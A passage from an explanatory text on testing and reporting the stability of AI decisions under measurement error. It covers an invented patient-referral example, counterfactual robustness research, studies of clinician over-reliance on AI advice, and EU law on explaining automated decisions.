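Even the best of these predictors is wrong often enough that a tester should check a model's claim about what would change its answer by running the edited input. The rerun should take place in a new conversation, because the old one contains the model's first answer and its claim about the edit, and either could influence the new answer. Mayne and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both tested edits this way.

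*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model to explain a decision may affect the decision. The tester should therefore record the decision first, using the deployed system's prompt, and ask about it afterwards. The comparison needs several runs of both the original and the edited version, as it does for the excess flip rate.

A proposal that passes this check is useful even if it changes the input more than necessary, because it gives the tester a place to start. Suppose a language model refers the invented patient at a lactate of 2.3, and its proposal for reversing that decision is a lactate of 1.5. If reruns confirm the reversal, the tester can try 1.9, halfway between the two. If the model doesn't refer him there either, the next value to try is 2.1, which is also the lower limit of the analyser's error. If it does refer him at 2.1, its decision changes somewhere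 between 1.9 and 2.1, outside the error bound. The decision could still flip and flip back between 2.1 and 2.3, so the tester should try a few values in that range too.

If the proposed edit does not change the decision, the tester knows only that the model's statement was wrong. Other edits may still change the decision, including ones the model labeled irrelevant.

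## Telling the person who relies on the decision

A clinician with a patient waiting won't read a list of simulated errors or a verifier's log. They need to know whether a measurement error could have changed the recommendation, and what to do if it could. For the invented patient, a short report could contain the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refer. The score is 0.76, and the rule refers at 0.5 or above. |
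| Errors assumed | Lactate ±0.2, heart rate ±4 and systolic pressure ±5, possibly all at once. Age is exact. |
| Verdict | Not stable. At a lactate of 2.1 and a pressure of 113, the score would be 0.45 and the rule would not refer. |
| Method | Exact calculation |
| Chance of a change | About 2.4%, or 1 in 42, if the errors are independent and evenly spread within their bounds |
| Inputs responsible | Lactate and pressure together |
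| Next step | If an unnecessary referral would do harm, first repeat the blood pressure or lactate with a more accurate method. |
| Not tested | Whether a referral is right for this patient |

Confirming the exact value of either of the two responsible readings would make the referral stable. The remaining errors could then lower the score by at most 0.23 or 0.24, depending on which one is confirmed, and the margin is 0.26. Confirming only the heart rate would not be enough.

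The wording of the verdict has to match the method. If sampling or a directed search finds no error that changes the decision, the report can state only that none was found. For sampling, it can also give an upper limit on the chance that an error changes the decision. Only a proof justifies the sentence "no error within these bounds changes the decision".

"Not stable" and "2.4%" would each mislead without the other, though they may look contradictory together. A clinician who saw only the verdict might distrust a referral that exact measurements would confirm about 98 times in 100. With only the percentage, the clinician would not know that it depends on an assumed distribution, or which readings to check. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 20 of the 23 health professionals asked wanted to know which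 features contributed to a model's recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain the recommendation was.

For a language model, the report should list the edits made to the text instead of giving error bounds for it, and should also state the number of runs and the temperature. It should include the model's explanation of what would have changed its answer only if a rerun has confirmed that explanation.

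### Measuring again

A more accurate measurement may differ from the recorded value, so it can fail to settle the decision. The chance that it will settle the decision is easy to calculate for the invented patient if we again assume that the true values are evenly spread within the bounds.

| Measured exactly | Result that makes the referral stable | Chance of that result |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 100.5 or higher | 19% |
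| Systolic pressure | About 108.7 or lower | 57% |
| Lactate | About 2.26 or higher | 59% |
| Lactate and pressure | Together they lower the score by at most 0.18 | 91% |

It makes sense to remeasure blood pressure first, because this takes only a minute or two, requires no blood sample, and is almost as likely to settle the decision as repeating the lactate test. If the new pressure is above 108.7, the clinician can repeat the lactate test next.

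A second reading from the same monitor helps less. If it shows 108 again, the true pressure can still be anywhere from 103 to 113. A different reading can be more useful. If the monitor now shows 103 and the pressure hasn't changed, the true pressure must be both between 98 and 108 and between 103 and 113. It is therefore at most 108, and the referral is stable.

Whether to measure again depends on the consequences of a wrong decision. Even perfect measurements would cancel only 2.4% of referrals like this one, so on average they would save at most 2.4% of what an unnecessary referral wastes. If that is an hour of a specialist's time, measuring again would save less than a minute and a half, and the clinician should probably just refer the patient.

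The calculation can give a different result for a patient whose score is 0.24, which is as far below the threshold as 0.76 is above it. The same errors still have a 2.4% chance of changing the decision, but the mistake would now be a missed referral. If a missed referral does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary one, measuring again is worth ten times as much.

### Asking a person or deferring

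A human reviewer can consider facts that the rule ignores, such as how ill the patient looks. But review takes staff time, and the AI's recommendation can influence the reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced ones, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

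A reviewer should therefore record a decision before seeing the AI's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier findings that people follow wrong advice less often when they have already made their own decision. But if the reviewer works from the same inaccurate lactate and pressure values, their judgement may be no more stable than the rule's.

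The system can also defer, meaning it withholds its recommendation and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers often assume that clinicians will then decide as they would have without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The cases were real hospital patients short of breath from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For each condition, the clinicians decided whether to give the standard treatment.

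Each clinician began with three cases without AI. In the next six, half the cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had marked as potentially harmful, usually because it was wrong. One group saw these predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place. The results for the conditions concerned were:

| | No AI | Harmful prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
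|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the excess of unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in this group had to confirm that it didn't mean this before continuing the survey. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had, although this comparison was exploratory. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

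Deferring would probably work less well for unstable decisions than it did in this experiment. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so about 89% of the predictions they withheld were wrong, but a stability test is run without knowing the right diagnosis. If the system withheld the invented patient's referral, it would hide a recommendation that exact measurements would almost certainly confirm, and a clinician might assume no referral was necessary. Showing the recommendation along with its weakness seems safer, though Jabbour and colleagues did not test that option.

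### Counterfactuals that change when the decision doesn't

The report for the invented patient gives one pair of values that would change the decision. Many other pairs would also change it, and a tiny difference in the record can determine which pair a search returns, as with the made-up potassium rule.

The same problem arises with the three small trees used earlier, which vote to refer if lactate is at least 2.2, if lactate is at least 2.0, and if pressure is below 111. Suppose lactate is 2.3 and the search minimises the total change, measured in units of the error bounds. The trees refer the patient at a pressure of either 106.1 or 105.9, but the explanations differ. At 106.1, the nearest counterfactual has a lactate just below 2.2 and a pressure of 111, a total change of 1.48. At 105.9, reaching those values takes a total change of 1.52. Lowering lactate alone to just below 2.0 takes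 only 1.5, so the explanation no longer mentions pressure.

The verdict changes between the same two readings. An error of 5 can take a pressure of 106.1 past 111, so a flip is possible, but it can't take 105.9 that far, so the referral is stable. Every yes-or-no verdict has a point where this happens, which is a good reason to report how much room is left. At 105.9, the margin is only 0.1 mmHg.

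Such jumps matter more when people act on the explanation. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues, 2021) describes a bank that turns down two loan applicants with similar finances. One learns that a slightly higher income would have been enough, while the other learns that they need a much higher income and other changes. Artelt and colleagues consider this unfair even if both refusals were correct.

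They measure the instability of a counterfactual by adding small random errors to the input and calculating how far the counterfactual moves on average. For a linear model with d inputs, they prove that the expected squared movement is d − 1 if the errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, and distance is Euclidean. This is because the nearest counterfactual is the point on the boundary directly opposite the input. Errors towards or away from the boundary don't move that point, but errors in the other d − 1 directions move it along the boundary.

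A loan applicant cares about the change that the bank recommends. In a linear model, that change depends only on the distance to the boundary, and its expected squared movement is 1, however many inputs there are. The expected squared movement of 49 with 50 inputs makes linear models look very unstable because it mostly reflects the input itself moving. The large jumps come from models with more complicated boundaries, like the three trees.

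#### Typical cases and regions

Artelt and colleagues propose choosing a counterfactual that resembles real data instead of the nearest one, and find evidence that such counterfactuals are more stable. However, the recommended change is usually larger, and a test for typical data excludes some real people.

Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, replace the single point with a region. The bank in their example tells the applicant that any salary between $50,000 and $54,200 would have led to approval. To find such a region, they look for the nearest x′ that keeps the new decision under every small change s in a chosen set S:

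minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′ + s) ≠ f(x) for every s in S

Their program starts with an ordinary nearest counterfactual and searches for a small change that would undo it. If it finds one, it adds that change to a list, computes a new counterfactual that survives everything on the list, and searches again. It stops when no small change undoes the result. If S is a box, the user gets an interval for each input and can choose any combination of values from those intervals. The method works for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks.

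Requiring a counterfactual to hold across a region, rather than at a single point, moves it further from the original input. To reverse the invented patient's referral, the score has to fall by slightly more than 0.26. For the reversal to hold despite errors as large as the stated bounds, the score would have to fall by a further 0.39, for a total of slightly more than 0.65, or two and a half times as much. A stability report doesn't need a region, because one flip within the bounds is enough to show that the decision is unstable.

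A region is more useful for showing where the decision holds. For this patient, the decision is to refer whenever lactate is at least 2.2, heart rate is at least 95 and pressure is at most 111, because even the lowest-scoring combination within these limits gives 0.53. A nurse who repeats all three measurements with accurate instruments can check the results against these limits without recalculating the score.

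People who have to act on a counterfactual face a different risk, because other events may also change their input values. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (Virgolin and Fracaros, 2022) gives the example of a patient at high risk of heart disease. Treating a vitamin deficiency is the smallest change that would put the patient in the low-risk group, but ordinary fluctuations in the body could undo it. In experiments on five data sets, Virgolin and Fracaros found that such disturbances can make ordinary counterfactuals much harder to carry out, or even impossible. It was easier to protect against disturbances to the features the person is supposed to change than to those that should stay the same.

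#### Which changes a counterfactual survives

"Robust" has several meanings in this research. Kostrzewa et al. (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish robustness to changes in the input, to imperfect execution by the user, to differences between models in an ensemble, and to later changes in the model. One kind doesn't imply another. Maragno and colleagues construct a linear model with a counterfactual that stays valid under any small error by the user but becomes invalid after a slight change to the model's weights. The change tilts the boundary, and a slight tilt can move it a long way at points far from the pivot.

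A report should identify the version of the model, because a counterfactual may no longer be valid after the developer retrains the model. Some methods try to anticipate retraining. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes one for random forests that gives a probability that the counterfactual will still be valid.

The set S also needs to be chosen as carefully as any other perturbation set. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (2026) requires a counterfactual to hold under every change within a region shaped by the spread of the training data. That region has the same weakness as the spread-based error bounds described earlier.

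### What readers do with the information

Controlled studies of how people use stability reports seem to be rare. Most of the evidence concerns other kinds of explanation, and much of it is discouraging. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) surveys the clinical research and concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

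In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one GPT-4 had written. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, an accuracy gain that small could easily be chance.

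The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. They often didn't cover the condition that had changed, and sometimes a persuasive detail led people away from a correct prediction. A stability report avoids part of this problem because it gives the results of changing the inputs. Readers could still become overconfident about changes that nobody tested.

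Research on explanations that resemble counterfactuals is also inconclusive. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* compared ordinary explanations with ones that explain why the AI chose one option over another. People followed wrong advice about equally often with both. However, when the AI was wrong, the option its choice was compared with was even worse, so the comparison could not steer anyone towards the right answer. *Show Me How* (2025) studied novices who received counterfactuals with help from a chatbot. It describes signs of over-reliance among novices and more caution among users who knew about the weaknesses of language models, but it did not measure over-reliance directly.

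The form of the explanation may also matter. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance, but could help when combined with images that highlight what the model responded to. This is a reason for a stability report to give numbers and a concrete next step instead of a fluent paragraph.

### Reading "stable" as "correct"

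Telling a clinician that a decision is stable may be more dangerous than telling them it is unstable, because they could easily conclude that a stable decision is right. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) encourages a similar inference. It presents a tool for editing heartbeat recordings and seeing how a model responds, and it treats an output that barely changes as an additional sign that the model is reliable.

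Users treat consistency as a sign of accuracy without being encouraged to. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants saw several answers from a language model to the same question, and some took agreement between them as a sign of accuracy. One participant liked having ten outputs because they provided "a little bit more confirmation". Agreement between reruns differs from stability under input errors, but people are tempted to draw the same conclusion from both. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), an AI assistant's consistency affected how much participants relied on it, but not their accuracy.

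The inference is weak, as the results on image classifiers and medical exam questions have shown. Wysocki and colleagues give a clinical example of how it could cause harm. They tested a real tool that gives cancer patients with COVID-19 a score from 0 to 3 and recommends discharge below 1. One invented patient had kidney problems after chemotherapy and needed to stay in hospital. The tool recommended discharge because it considers only the severity of COVID-19 and was not designed to recognise this kind of emergency. More accurate measurements would not have helped, and a stability test could have passed the discharge.

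Of the 23 health professionals, 15 followed the recommendation. In a similar case, where the tool also showed which features had contributed to the score, 11 followed a wrong recommendation to discharge. The explanation may have helped, but the two cases involved different patients, and everyone saw them in the same order.

A reassuring signal had a larger effect in a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. The physicians also judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI. But when physicians had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, and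 in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so the questions with such sources may have been harder in other ways. A "stable" label also differs from a citation, but both can make a wrong answer look better supported than it is, and the label has even less to do with whether the answer is right.

Experience may not correct the mistake either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 physicians treat 60 imaginary patients, whom an AI had supposedly classified as highly or only slightly sensitive to a drug. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision, but they still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated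 the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, when the correct rating for both was 50.

Some precautions take little effort. "Measurement error would not change this recommendation" is harder to misread than "stable", and the line about what nobody tested should appear even when the result is good. It is less clear how often to show this information. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that explanations of why the AI's advice might be wrong reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when they appeared only at moments of high trust, but helped less when they appeared every time. Warnings about instability might also become less effective if clinicians see them constantly. But if a system reports only unstable decisions, clinicians may start to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

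A trial could settle some of this, provided it includes decisions that are stable but wrong. In *Show or Suppress?* (2021), an experiment on explanations with uncertain inputs, participants scored wines with a model's help, and the researchers compared each person's score with both the model's score and the true one. A trial of stability reports needs both comparisons, because a report could make clinicians agree with the model more often without making their decisions more accurate.

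### What the law requires

In Europe, people affected by an automated decision may have a right to some of this information. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

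The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. Its main purpose is to let people contest the decision.

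The Court then suggested an explanation close to the methods described here. A national court could find it sufficient to tell the person the extent to which a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This wording leaves the choice to the national court, so the judgment does not oblige companies to provide counterfactuals. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's non-binding press release about the case, suggests that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

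The judgment doesn't discuss measurement error or combinations of inputs, and a company could give a true answer that omits something important. For the invented patient, the company could correctly say that the decision changes if lactate alone is below 1.975, without mentioning that a much smaller error in lactate is enough if the pressure is also wrong. The patient would learn this from a minimal flipping set.

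People have a separate right to see the data a company holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. The two rights are more useful together because someone who knows which entries could have changed the decision knows which ones to check first.

#### Trade secrets

Telling people how far their data could vary before the decision changes can reveal how a model works. The invented patient's referral changes if lactate falls by 0.325, heart rate falls by 13 or pressure rises by 8.7, with the other inputs fixed. Anyone who knows these three numbers can work out that, compared with one heartbeat per minute, one unit of lactate counts 40 times as much and one unit of pressure 1.5 times as much. A company that sells credit scores would have reason to object to disclosing such numbers.

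Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more than it already had. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had concluded that the company should provide, among other things, the formula and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. The Court of Justice held that a company must give information it considers secret to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It did not decide whether Dun & Bradstreet must disclose everything the expert listed. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

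#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on whole systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or its surroundings. An inaccurate lactate reading seems to be such an error. The article sets no numerical standard for resilience and does not require a stability test for each decision. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

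The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and Article 14 mentions the tendency to rely too heavily on their output. Vinas and colleagues cite the oversight requirement as a reason for their experiments, and their results suggest that having a physician in charge is a weak safeguard by itself.
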